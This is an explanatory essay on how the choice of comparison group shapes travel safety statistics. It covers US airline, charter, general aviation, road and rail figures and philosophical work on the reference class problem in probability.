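# Choosing the Comparison Group for Travel Safety: Airliners, General Aviation, Road and Rail

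## Reference classes and the categories used in transport statistics

US-registered civilian aircraft had about 1,201 accidents in 2024, which killed 321 people. These preliminary counts come from *Airplane Crashes*, a web page by the National Safety Council, a US non-profit that tracks accidental injury. None of the deaths involved a scheduled airline. Of the 316 people who died aboard an aircraft, 300 were in general aviation, which is mostly private flying in small planes, and 16 were on other commercial flights, such as charters. The other five people killed were not aboard an aircraft.

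So "how dangerous are planes?" has several correct answers for the same year. Someone with a ticket to Denver needs the airline figure, which is zero, though a single year is weak evidence. Someone considering a ride in a neighbour's four-seat Cessna needs the general aviation figure of 300 and some idea of how much of that flying took place. Neither figure is much help to someone thinking of chartering a jet. AIN's *Business Jet Accident Fatalities Drop Nearly 35% in 2024* (2025), from an aviation trade publication, gives a more relevant preliminary count of five fatal accidents and 15 deaths in US-registered business jets.

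News totals often make it hard to tell these groups apart. At one point in 2025, FOX 10 Phoenix's *Deadly U.S. plane crashes in 2025* put the year's toll so far at 188 or more deaths in 60 US aviation incidents, including 67 in a single collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter. That total doesn't show the risk to an airline passenger or to a private pilot. *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, publicly attacked a *New York Times Magazine* article titled "Is Air Travel Getting Less Safe?" "Air travel" might mean airline flights alone, which had no deaths in 2024, or every civil flight in the country, which had 321.

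### Rates, exposure and reference classes

A count of deaths says little about risk until one knows how much travel produced it. A rate supplies the missing part:

rate = number of events ÷ amount of exposure

A safety rate divides a chosen count (the numerator), such as accidents, fatal accidents or deaths, by exposure, the amount of travel in miles, hours, trips or flights. For example, the pilots' group AOPA counted 1,064 general aviation accidents in 2024, or 3.69 per 100,000 flight hours, according to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026). These figures imply about 29 million flight hours. If the true figure were 20 million, the same number of accidents would give a rate about 44% higher.

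A reference class is a group of cases used to judge how likely an outcome is in a single case, based on how often it occurs in the group. In an invented example, boats make 10,000 crossings to an island in a year and break down on 20 of them, a rate of 2 per 1,000. A large ferry makes 8,000 of the crossings and breaks down 8 times (1 per 1,000), while small motorboats make the other 2,000 and break down 12 times (6 per 1,000). The counts are correct, but a ferry passenger who relies on the overall rate will think the risk is twice what it is, and a motorboat passenger will think it is a third of what it is.

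Motorboat crossings can be divided further, for example by season. Suppose 10 of the 12 motorboat breakdowns happened on 500 winter crossings. The motorboat's breakdown rate is then 20 per 1,000 crossings in winter and about 1.3 per 1,000 in the rest of the year, hardly worse than the ferry's. The reference class problem is deciding how far to divide the crossings and by which characteristics, since each crossing belongs to many groups with different breakdown rates and the data alone don't determine which group to use.

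### How US statistics divide flying

US accident statistics group flights mainly by the federal rules that govern them, and the categories are named after the rule numbers. The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* defines Part 121 as air carrier flights in aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats or, for cargo, room for more than 7,500 pounds of payload. It defines Part 135 as commuter and on-demand flights below those limits, and general aviation as all other US civil flying. All three categories exclude military aircraft and aircraft registered abroad, so these figures normally leave out a foreign airline's flight into New York.

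The table sets an ordinary flight beside each category, with the accident counts for 2018 from the NTSB's *Aviation Data & Stats*.

| Category | An ordinary flight | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 121 | A ticketed Boeing 737 flight from Chicago to Denver | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Part 135 | A sightseeing flight with a tour company | 42 | 7 | 16 |
| General aviation | A private pilot taking the family away for the weekend | 1,275 | 224 | 379 |

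Readers cannot use the accident counts to rank the categories by risk because the table does not include exposure, but the counts do show which category accounts for most of any pooled total. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Statistics Annual Report 2025* (2025), general aviation has historically accounted for nine in ten aviation deaths and injuries.

None of the three is as uniform as its example suggests. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Air Carrier Fatalities*, Part 121 covers non-scheduled passenger flights and cargo as well as scheduled airlines, so the crash of a freighter with only its crew aboard goes into the same column as the crash of a full airliner. Part 135 is even more mixed. The NTSB (2024) reviewed more than 500 accidents in that sector, which includes commuter airlines, air tours, air ambulances and business jet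 charters. These operate under the same rules, but their passengers have little else in common.

General aviation is a leftover category that includes very different kinds of flying. The Bureau's glossary describes a range from corporate jets with professional crews to home-built aerobatic planes with one piston engine. In the NTSB's 2018 figures, 852 of the 1,292 general aviation aircraft that had accidents were on personal flights, 202 were on instructional flights, 50 were doing crop work and similar jobs, and 4 were on executive or corporate flights. The accident rate for general aviation as a whole therefore mostly reflects personal and instructional flying. It may be a poor guide to the safety of corporate jets, although judging their safety would require the total hours they flew as well as the number that had accidents.

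The same aircraft can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. A business jet flies under Part 135 when it carries charter customers, but is normally in general aviation when it carries its owner. A count of "business jet accidents" therefore includes accidents from more than one official category.

The line between Parts 121 and 135 has also moved. Until March 20, 1997, Part 135 applied to aircraft with up to 30 seats, and since then it has applied only to those with fewer than 10. The same 19-seat commuter plane therefore moved from Part 135 to Part 121. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Distribution of Transportation Fatalities by Mode* warns that this makes it hard to compare either category before and after the change.

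Published rates for the same named category can differ. For general aviation in 2024, AOPA reports 0.57 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours and the National Safety Council reports 0.721, about a quarter more. The Federal Aviation Administration's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives 0.68, but this is an estimate for the fiscal year, which begins in October. Preliminary data probably explain some of the remaining difference. The label "general aviation, 2024" is therefore not enough to identify which accidents and hours a figure includes.

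### Where international bodies draw the line

Outside the United States, statistics usually divide flying into commercial and non-commercial, and the pattern is similar. In 2024, accidents to aircraft registered in the European Union killed 91 people, 91.2% of them on non-commercial flights, according to AVweb's *EU Air Accident Fatalities Declined in 2024*. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, also lists non-commercial business flights separately, and AIN's *European Fatal Aircraft Accidents Rose with Traffic Levels in 2024* (2025) reported no fatal accidents in that group in 2024. American statistics would include such flights in general aviation.

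Groups that track airliners worldwide decide for themselves which flights to count, and the aircraft maker Airbus counts a narrow set. Its *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2025) includes only revenue flights by jets. It excludes business jets because they operate in a different environment, and nearly all jets built outside the West because Airbus lacks the information.

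These boundaries can change even the direction of a trend. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, counted 4 fatal accidents in 2025, down from 10 the year before, according to Mexico Business News' *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025*. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted 8, up from 7, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Airbus counted 3 in its *Traffic and Accidents in 2025*. A journalist could therefore cite a respectable source for either a rise in fatal airline accidents in 2025 or a fall of more than half. With counts this small, moving two or three accidents across a boundary is enough to reverse the trend.

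### Roads and railways

Road figures pool different kinds of deaths at least as much as air figures do. In US statistics "highway" means any public road, so the highway death total includes people killed on residential streets. It also includes people who were not in a vehicle. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Pocket Guide to Transportation 2026* (2026) lists 40,901 road deaths for 2023. Just under 24,000 were occupants of cars and light trucks (including vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles), 7,314 were pedestrians and 1,166 were cyclists.

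Motorcycles are the clearest case for splitting the total. Their riders accounted for 6,335 of the deaths, or about 15%, but only about 0.4% of the passenger miles on the road (a passenger mile is one person carried one mile). Buses had 32 occupant deaths in the year and roughly 17 times the passenger miles of motorcycles. An average over all road users therefore understates the risk per mile for motorcyclists, overstates it for bus passengers, and is not quite right for car drivers.

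Road type is a second way to divide the same travel. American interstates, like British motorways, are divided roads with limited access and no ordinary junctions. Arterial roads carry heavy traffic between major points, and local roads mainly give access to homes and other property. Drivers of identical cars may therefore belong in different groups if one is travelling 400 miles between cities and the other is on the school run.

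US statistics divide passenger rail into four main groups, and their American names can mislead. Intercity trains are mostly Amtrak's. Commuter rail runs between a city and its suburbs on ordinary railway track. "Heavy rail" is the official term for a metro or subway, which runs on tracks reserved for it, while light rail includes trams. In 2023, Amtrak accounted for 5.8 billion of the about 26 billion passenger miles across all four groups, and metros accounted for almost twice as much as Amtrak. The Bureau counts deaths on commuter trains under rail but deaths on metros and trams under transit, along with those on city buses, so the place to look up the safety of a subway ride is the transit table.

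### The choices behind every comparison

Accident rates also depend on which events are counted. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight near Portland, Oregon, with 177 people aboard. Eight had minor injuries and nobody died, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB's definition of an accident requires a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and this event qualified because of the damage. It therefore raises the airline accident rate for 2024 but not the fatal accident rate. The NTSB includes sabotage, suicide and other intentional acts in its accident counts but excludes them from its rates.

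The measure of exposure is also a choice, and official tables use different measures for different kinds of travel. The Bureau's pocket guide gives deaths per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft, per 100 million vehicle miles for roads and per 100 million train miles for railways. Readers cannot compare these three rates directly to find the safest kind of travel. A train mile, for example, is one train moving one mile, however many passengers it carries.

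The right comparison also depends on the traveller's alternatives. A rate for driving is no use to someone going from New York to London. A pilot deciding whether to fly a small plane to a town 200 miles away needs the figures for that kind of private flying and for the drive, and needs the airline figures only if an airline serves the town.

The time span can matter as much as anything else on the list. A comparison limited to calendar year 2024 includes no deaths on US scheduled airlines. Extending the period by 29 days adds the collision near Washington on January 29, 2025, which killed all 67 people aboard the airliner and the Army helicopter. Airbus notes that a single year may not reflect the long-term trend and bases its accident rates on a ten-year moving average.

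## Why one journey has many different probabilities of death

Ladkin (1997), in *To Drive or To Fly*, uses two invented airlines to show how the reference class problem affects a single flight.

Cornbread Airlines has 20 aircraft with 100 seats each. Each aircraft makes 500 flights a year with every seat full, and nobody flies with the airline twice. In ten years Cornbread has two crashes, which kill everyone aboard. Birdseed Airlines operates 40 of the same aircraft in the same way and has one such crash.

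| | Passengers in ten years | Deaths | Death rate | Deaths per million passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornbread | 10 million | 200 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| Birdseed | 20 million | 100 | 1 in 200,000 | 5 |
| Both together | 30 million | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Ladkin then supposes that his travel agent always books him on one of these two airlines. Knowing only that, he would put his risk at the pooled figure of 1 in 100,000. Once he knew the airline, he would put it at twice that for Cornbread or half that for Birdseed. He argues that if the flight has a single objective chance of killing him, these frequencies can't determine it, because the number he gets depends on how much he knows about his booking.

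### How a pooled rate depends on the mix

The pooled rate is a weighted average of the two airlines' rates. To get the total deaths, multiply each airline's passengers by its death rate and add the results. Dividing by the total number of passengers then gives:

pooled rate = (Cornbread's share of passengers × its rate) + (Birdseed's share × its rate)

Cornbread carries a third of the passengers and Birdseed two thirds, so in deaths per million passengers:

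(1/3 × 20) + (2/3 × 5) = 10

For any number of groups, the combined rate is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, where each r is a group's rate, each w is its share of the exposure, and the shares add up to 1. The shares must use the same measure of exposure as the rate, so for a rate per mile, each w is a share of the miles. A plain average of the two airlines' rates would give 12.5, which is wrong because it gives Cornbread's 10 million passengers the same weight as Birdseed's 20 million.

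If Cornbread grows until it carries half of the passengers, while both airlines stay as safe as before, the pooled rate rises from 10 to 12.5 deaths per million, or 1 in 80,000. If Cornbread instead shrinks to a tenth of the traffic, the pooled rate falls to 6.5. The pooled rate can even move in the opposite direction to both airlines' rates. If each airline cuts its death rate by 10% while Cornbread grows to half of the traffic, the pooled rate rises from 10 to 11.25. Similarly, the overall rate for a real category such as general aviation can change just because instructional flying grew faster than corporate flying.

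The formula also shows that the figure of 1 in 100,000 in Ladkin's story applies to the agent's clients only if the agent books a third of them on Cornbread. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the airlines, a client who doesn't yet know the airline faces a risk of 1 in 80,000.

### Why a different theory of probability doesn't remove the problem

Frequentists define probability as how often an outcome occurs in a long series of cases. A single flight is not a series, so a frequentist has to use the rate from some group of flights. The flight belongs to many groups with different rates, and choosing among them is the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, traces the problem to the logician John Venn in 1866 and its standard statement to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1949. Richard von Mises, another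 frequentist, held that a single case has no defined probability. That position is consistent, but it gives passengers no estimate of their risk on a particular flight.

Philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as fatal to frequentism. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that versions of four rival theories also face it. One of these, the classical theory, counts equally possible cases, and the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The logical theory defines probability as the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, so the probability depends on which facts about the flight are included in the evidence. The propensity theory treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, but one flight is an instance of many set-ups, such as a Cornbread flight, a winter flight, or a winter flight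 with a tired crew.

Under the fourth theory, subjectivism, a probability is a person's degree of belief. Hájek poses a dilemma for this theory. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, a passenger may give the flight a 99% chance of crashing as long as he gives it a 1% chance of not crashing, and nobody should plan a trip on that basis. If beliefs must also fit the evidence, the passenger has to know which of the recorded frequencies to fit them to, which is the reference class problem again. Hájek calls the versions that escape the problem "no-theory theories" because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

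Hájek offers a partial solution by separating the question of what a flight's probability of death really is from the question of which probability should guide a person. He argues that the first question goes away once we accept that every probability is relative to some condition. A risk of 1 in 50,000 given a Cornbread flight is consistent with a risk of 1 in 100,000 given a booking by the agent, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. This seems a good answer to Ladkin's puzzle about objective chance. But Hájek concedes that the second question remains, and that is the one a traveller cares about.

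Some philosophers think a better theory of probability can solve the reference class problem. *The propensity theory* (2007), published in the same journal issue as Hájek's article, proposes a solution that restates the propensity theory using causal models and decision theory. Even if this solution works, passengers can't use it because they don't have a causal model of their flight.

The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed a subjectivist account of risk in medicine, treating a patient's risk as the doctor's degree of belief. He argued that if the doctor knows only the rate in the patient's population, the doctor's belief should equal that rate. Devanesan replied that doctors nearly always know more. Suppose 3% of the patient's population has a heart attack within ten years, and the patient is also a smoker and an athlete. Calling the risk a belief doesn't help the doctor choose among the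 rates for these groups. I find this objection hard to answer, and it applies equally to a passenger who knows the airline, the aircraft model and the weather.

### Choosing the narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". If two crashes are enough for a reliable rate, that means using Cornbread's rate rather than the pooled one for a passenger with a Cornbread ticket.

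Thorn states the rule in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, following the philosopher John Pollock. If we know how often an outcome occurs in a class, we have a reason to use that frequency as the probability for any member. That reason fails if we also know that the frequency is different in a subclass to which the member belongs. For example, if we know that 5% of dogs have fleas, we have a reason to put the chance that Flint the dachshund has fleas at 5%, but knowing a different rate for dachshunds overrides it.

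Always preferring the narrower class leads to absurd results, because the narrowest class containing a flight is that flight alone, and its death rate will turn out to be either zero or some fixed share of those aboard. Henry Kyburg noticed this problem and proposed stating frequencies as ranges. A narrower class then overrides a broader one only if the broader class's figure lies at least partly outside the narrower class's range. For example, if 25% of Californians have degrees, and all one knows about southern Californians is that the figure is between 10% and 40%, one can keep using 25% for a southern Californian. Thorn argues that Kyburg's condition leaves some broad classes in use when they should be overridden. In a later article, *On the preference for more specific reference classes* (2017), Thorn argues that one can often use the broader class's frequency to estimate the narrower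 one's, which removes the need to choose between them.

Kyburg also noticed that people can rig a class. One could group Flint with every dachshund that died before the age of twelve, and conclude that he will almost certainly die young. In Ladkin's road version, every driver now in a low-risk group was once younger and in a higher-risk group, and survived. So the safest drivers of all are high-risk drivers who will later become low-risk ones. The statistic is correct but useless, because a usable class has to be defined by facts available before the outcome, and nobody can tell which drivers belong to this one until they have survived.

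### Homogeneous classes and model selection

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, proposed using the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if no further division of it changes the frequency of the outcome. Under this rule, Cornbread's flights should not be divided by seat colour if seat colour makes no difference to the risk, because the division would only leave less data in each group. But Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that no finite amount of data can confirm that a class is homogeneous, because the condition covers every possible division.

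*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) has the more modest aim of helping courts choose between two proposed classes. In its example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, to make her background risk look low. The defendant points out that she smokes. Both classes are plausible, so the jury's intuition is little help.

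Cheng treats the choice of comparison group as model selection, the statistical problem of deciding how complicated a model should be. A group that is too narrow predicts new cases badly because it fits chance variation in past data, like a curve that bends to pass through every point on a graph. If the group is too broad, it misses real patterns, as a straight line does when the points clearly curve.

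Ladkin's airlines show how such a test can work. One common criterion, Akaike's, scores a model by adding two points for each number estimated from the data and subtracting twice the natural logarithm of the likelihood (the probability of the recorded data under the model). The model with the lower score is preferred. Cornbread had two crashes in 100,000 flights, and Birdseed had one in 200,000. Separate crash rates require one more estimated number than a shared rate, which adds two points, but their better fit subtracts only about 1.4. The criterion therefore selects the shared rate of 1 in 100,000, even for a passenger on Cornbread. With ten times as many flights and crashes, the better fit would subtract about 14 points, and separate rates would be preferred.

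This calculation has to use crashes rather than deaths, because everyone on an aircraft died together. Treating the 300 deaths as independent events would make the evidence for separate rates look a hundred times stronger than it is.

Cheng's method partly explains what "reliable" means in Reichenbach's rule. It doesn't identify the one correct class, and Cheng says that nobody knows how to find the single best model. A court doesn't need the best model because it only has to decide which side's proposal is better. A traveller comparing two published rates is in a similar position, but someone without a shortlist is not.

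In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, a reply to Cheng, Franklin (2010) accepts Akaike's criterion as one of several respectable options but prefers a simpler method, which is to find the characteristics that correlate with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. Franklin discusses Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips. The court used the average for Nigerian smugglers caught at the same New York airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, but there was no reason to think that this affected the amount he carried. The method works well only when the resulting class contains enough cases.

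### When two classes overlap

Ladkin's airline example is easy in one respect, because the pooled group includes all of Cornbread's flights. Often neither class contains the other. Suppose a flight is with an airline whose death rate is 1 in 50,000, on an aircraft model whose rate is 1 in 200,000, and nobody has figures for that airline's flights on that model. Neither class is narrower, so Reichenbach's rule gives no answer. In such cases, he advised making no judgement and collecting more data.

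Roth and Tolbert illustrate the difficulty with a rodeo that 1,000 people attend and only 10 pay to enter. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts present paid, as did two of the three Canadians, and the question is whether Alfred, the only Canadian Boy Scout, paid. The proportion who paid is 1% among everyone present, 90% among Boy Scouts and 67% among Canadians. Alfred must have paid, although Roth and Tolbert present the question as open. Nine Boy Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups. The example would work as intended if at least eleven people had paid. When data for a group are missing, it is worth checking whether known totals can supply them.

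Where totals don't help, one option is a range. Thorn suggests that if an outcome has a frequency of 40% in one class and 60% in the other, it is reasonable to put the probability somewhere between the two. That can go wrong if the two characteristics interact. In Devanesan's example, doctors know what two drugs do separately, but this doesn't show whether the drugs taken together will add to each other's effects, cancel them out or do harm. Likewise, an airline and an aircraft that each have a good record could be a bad combination if the crews have no training on that aircraft.

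Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, goes further and derives a single number. If the frequencies in the two classes are r₁ and r₂, the probability is:

r₁r₂ ÷ [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)]

The formula comes from pairing each member of one class with each member of the other and keeping only the pairs in which both members have the same outcome. In Thorn's example, 60% of the people in a building's south-facing flats own cars, as do 40% of those on the third floor. For Robert, who lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor, the formula gives a 50% probability of owning a car, which seems sensible.

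For air crashes, the formula gives a strange answer. If the airline's crash rate is 1 in 50,000 and the aircraft model's is 1 in 200,000, the result is about 1 in 10 billion, far below either. This happens because the formula treats 50% as neutral, so it counts any lower rate as evidence of safety, and two low rates reinforce each other. The overall rate for all flights is a more natural neutral point. If that is 1 in 100,000, the airline has twice the usual risk and the aircraft model has half, so multiplying the two effects gives 1 in 100,000. But this calculation assumes that the effects are independent, and checking that would require the missing data.

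Franklin regards conflicts of this kind as unsolved. The choice between the two classes hardly matters if their rates are close, but if the rates are far apart, any way of combining them is unreliable, and people have to argue about which characteristic matters more.

### What changes with many predictions

Roth and Tolbert show that the arbitrariness doesn't have to build up when an insurer or a hospital makes thousands of predictions. They consider two statistical models that both match the recorded frequencies in every class anyone has checked, but often assign different probabilities to the same individual.

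Their method uses the disagreement itself as a new reference class. It works as follows:

1. Collect the cases where the two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen tolerance, ε. Separate those where the first model's prediction is higher from those where the second's is higher, and take the larger group.
2. Compare the predictions with what actually happened in that group. The models' average predictions there are more than ε apart, so the true frequency can't be within ε/2 of both. At least one model is wrong about the group.
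3. Correct that model, which reduces its average squared error, and repeat.

The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. The theorem, which Roth and Tolbert take from their own earlier work, guarantees that with high probability the final models differ by more than ε in at most a fraction ε of cases. Neither final model is less accurate than the one it started from. In their worked example, the models end up within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. This takes roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 data points, ignoring constant factors.

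That is useful for hospital readmissions, but a tolerance of 5 percentage points is far too coarse for air crashes. Two models that estimated the risk of death at zero and 4% would count as agreeing. Distinguishing Cornbread from Birdseed requires a tolerance of about 1 in 100,000. With that tolerance, and assuming the models start with an equally small average squared error, the same formula gives about 3 quadrillion data points. This amount is sufficient but not necessarily the minimum, so a method designed for rare events might need much less. Still, the theorem offers little practical help with airline risk.

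It also does not settle the probability for a single case, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge. The two models may still disagree about a particular passenger. Even if they agree, both could be wrong about that passenger, because the data can only test their predictions for groups.

### The evidence for a journey and the comparison for a decision

These rules concern what the evidence supports for a particular journey. That is a separate question from which comparison a person needs for a decision, and people often answer one when they need to answer the other.

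Ladkin imagines a high-risk driver and a low-risk driver in neighbouring seats on an airliner. The evidence about the flight is almost the same for both. But their risks on the road are very different, so each would have needed a different comparison when deciding whether to fly or drive. Even a clear estimate of the flight's risk may not show which option is safer for either of them.

Conversely, a figure can be a poor estimate for any one traveller but exactly right for a decision. A regulator who expects the two invented airlines to carry another 30 million passengers in the same proportions can multiply by the pooled rate and forecast 300 deaths. Using the separate rates would give the same total. But a passenger deciding whether to swap a Cornbread ticket for a Birdseed one needs the separate rates. If the recorded rates are taken at face value, the swap reduces the risk by 15 deaths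 per million passengers, while comparing Birdseed with the pooled rate would suggest a reduction of only 5.

Travellers can sometimes make a decision without choosing a comparison group. If they would take a flight at a risk of 1 in 50,000 and also at 1 in 200,000, they don't need to know which figure is better. Devanesan holds that when someone has no way of estimating how the relevant causes interact, there is no rational degree of belief to adopt. Yet he also observes that people form reasonably accurate judgements about single cases all the time, since otherwise they couldn't safely leave the house. Part of the explanation may be that many everyday choices would be the same across a wide range of probabilities.

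The purpose of the comparison can also change which facts should define the class. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* argues that the best class for explaining an event is not always the best one for predicting it. After a crash, an investigator may compare the flight with others that had ice on the wings, because ice may explain what happened. A passenger booking three months ahead can't use that class, because nobody knows yet whether there will be ice.

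## Airliners and general aviation: how far apart they are and why

US airlines had one fatal accident for every 16.3 million flight hours from 2001 to 2017, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020). That is 0.006 per 100,000 hours. Published rates for general aviation in 2024 range from 0.57 to 0.72, so an hour of general aviation was roughly 100 times as likely to include a fatal accident as an hour of airline flying.

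That comparison mixes different years, and general aviation has become safer. NTSB rates reprinted by NBAA, a business aviation trade association, average 1.26 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of general aviation for 2001–2013. The ratio over roughly the same years as the airline figure was therefore about 200 to 1.

A single year's fatal accident rate is almost useless as a measure of airline safety. Airlines fly about 18 million hours a year, so one fatal accident raises the rate from zero to about 0.006 per 100,000 hours, and a second raises it to about 0.011. The National Safety Council gives a rate of 0.0 for scheduled airlines in 2024. The collision near Washington in January 2025 was enough by itself to bring the 2025 rate to about the long-run average.

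Even the 17-year rate depends on which accidents the NTSB counts. It lists 23 fatal airline accidents for 2001–2017, but a rate of one per 16.3 million hours over the roughly 310 million hours flown gives only 19. The other four are almost certainly the airliners hijacked on September 11, 2001, because the NTSB leaves intentional acts out of its rates. Including them would raise the rate to about 0.0074 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours.

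Airlines worldwide had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016 (IATA, 2026). If the average flight lasts two hours, the newer rate is about 0.009 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, close to the American rate.

Part 135 operations fall somewhere between the airlines and general aviation in safety. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. On-Demand Air Taxi Safety Data* stops at 2014, when the fatal accident rate was 0.23 per 100,000 hours. The NTSB's *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024) reviewed 116 fatal accidents from 2010 to 2022, about nine a year, and found that Part 135 accident rates stayed above the airlines' throughout. The NTSB could not calculate a rate for single-pilot operators because the FAA doesn't estimate their hours separately. Vertical Aviation International's *The Safety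 Dividend* gives a newer figure for helicopters, a Part 135 rate of 0.46 in 2024.

| Group | Period | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| US airlines (Part 121) | 2001–2017 | 0.006 |
| Part 135, on-demand | 2014 | 0.23 |
| Part 135, helicopters only | 2024 | 0.46 |
| General aviation (FAA) | Fiscal 2024 | 0.68 |
| General aviation (FAA, not final) | Fiscal 2025 | 0.61 |
| General aviation (estimate) | Fiscal 2026, to August 24 | 0.52 |

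General Aviation News' *Fatal Accident Rate Down So Far in FY 2026* (2026) reports the fiscal 2025 rate, the lowest on record for a full year. The 2026 estimate comes from *FlySafe Flyer* (2026), the newsletter of the GAJSC, a joint committee of the FAA and the industry. The committee's mid-January estimate was 0.47, so the final figure may differ again. At 0.52, general aviation's rate would still be about 85 times the airlines' long-run rate.

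### Why there are three rates for 2024

The three rates are 0.57 per 100,000 hours from AOPA, 0.68 from the FAA and 0.72 from the National Safety Council.

AOPA's figure comes from its 36th Richard G. McSpadden Report, an annual review of accidents released in November 2026. AIN reports that the figure is based on 164 fatal accidents, which implies about 28.8 million flight hours. The FAA counted 195 fatal accidents, which at a rate of 0.68 implies about 28.7 million. So AOPA and the FAA agree almost exactly on how much flying there was but disagree on the number of fatal accidents.

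Scope explains part of the difference. AOPA's *The Richard G. McSpadden Report* covers helicopters of all sizes and aeroplanes weighing up to 12,500 pounds at takeoff, including those on charter flights. It leaves out gliders, balloons, gyrocopters and powered parachutes. AOPA says the aircraft it covers do 99% of general aviation flying, so the exclusions barely affect the hours, but they affect the accident count more. In the NTSB's 2018 figures, gliders, balloons and "other" aircraft made up 67 of the 1,292 general aviation aircraft that had accidents, or 5%. If they made up the same share of the FAA's 195 fatal accidents, they would account for about 10 of the 31 in the gap.

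A little more of the gap comes from the different reporting periods. The FAA's fiscal year ran from October 2023 to September 2024, so it includes the last quarter of 2023 instead of the last quarter of 2024. AOPA counted 186 fatal accidents in 2023, more than in 2024, and a quarter of the difference between the two years is five or six accidents. About half of the gap is still unexplained. The counts also differed for 2022, when AOPA counted 181 fatal accidents and the FAA 242, again on nearly identical hours.

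The National Safety Council's rate covers calendar 2024, like AOPA's, but is probably based on fewer flight hours. General aviation had about 1.7 deaths per fatal accident in both the FAA's 2024 figures and the NTSB's 2018 figures. If the same ratio holds for the Council's 300 deaths, there were about 176 fatal accidents, and a rate of 0.721 implies about 24.5 million hours. That is some 4 million hours below the other totals, which would make sense if the Council's figure excludes charter flying. This is a guess based on a ratio, and the Council's death count is preliminary.

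Nobody measures the hours directly, so AOPA takes them from an annual FAA survey of aircraft activity. Any error in the survey carries over into the rate. It is therefore better to follow one organisation's series than to switch between several when judging whether general aviation is getting safer.

### How much the rates differ within general aviation

Burgess, Boyd and Boyd (2018), in *Fatal General Aviation Accidents in Furtherance of Business (1996–2015)*, compared pilots flying for their own business, such as to visit a client, with pilots flying for recreation. Both groups flew single-engine piston aeroplanes with four to six seats. The researchers excluded professional pilots, home-built aircraft and flights in Alaska. They expected business flights to be riskier, because a fixed appointment can pressure a pilot to fly in bad weather or darkness.

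In 1996–2000, business flights had 3.4 fatal accidents per million hours and recreational flights had 10.1. The recreational rate was three to six times the business rate in each of the four periods the researchers examined. Even in 2011–2015, its best period, business flying had a fatal accident rate 38 times that of the airlines, though the researchers warn that one bad airline crash could have changed that ratio dramatically.

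Corporate flying, where a company employs professional pilots, is a separate case. NBAA's table allows a comparison with other kinds of flying from 2004 to 2013. The figures here are simple averages of the yearly rates.

| Kind of flying | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Airlines | 0.008 |
| Corporate, with paid professional pilots | 0.016 |
| Business, with the traveller as pilot | 0.20 |
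| Part 135, on-demand | 0.36 |
| All general aviation | 1.24 |

On these figures, corporate flying had about twice the airlines' rate, and general aviation as a whole had nearly 80 times the corporate rate. NBAA makes a stronger claim for corporate flying, citing 0.07 accidents of any kind per 100,000 hours in 2010, against 0.16 for scheduled airlines. But many airline accidents are nonfatal turbulence injuries, so total accidents are a poor basis for comparing the two. A private consultancy compiled the corporate and business rates for NBAA, which has an interest in low rates. The business rates, at least, agree well with independent work. They average 0.36 for 1996–2000, and Burgess and colleagues' figure for those years is equivalent to 0.34.

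Not every private jet belongs in the corporate row. AIN (2026) lists four fatal accidents to US-registered business jets in 2025, which killed 15 people. All four flights were under Part 91, the general operating rules that cover most private flying. Those rules apply both to an owner who flies his own jet and to a company with two salaried captains, so Part 91 status alone doesn't show that a flight was corporate.

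The evidence is patchier for instruction, crop spraying and helicopters. According to Australian Flying's *Training accidents on the decline* (2026), Australian investigators found that flight training accidents fell from more than four per 100,000 flights in 2015 to fewer than two in 2024. Helicopters had three times the rate of fixed-wing aircraft. These figures count all accidents per flight, so they can't be compared directly with the American rates for fatal accidents per hour.

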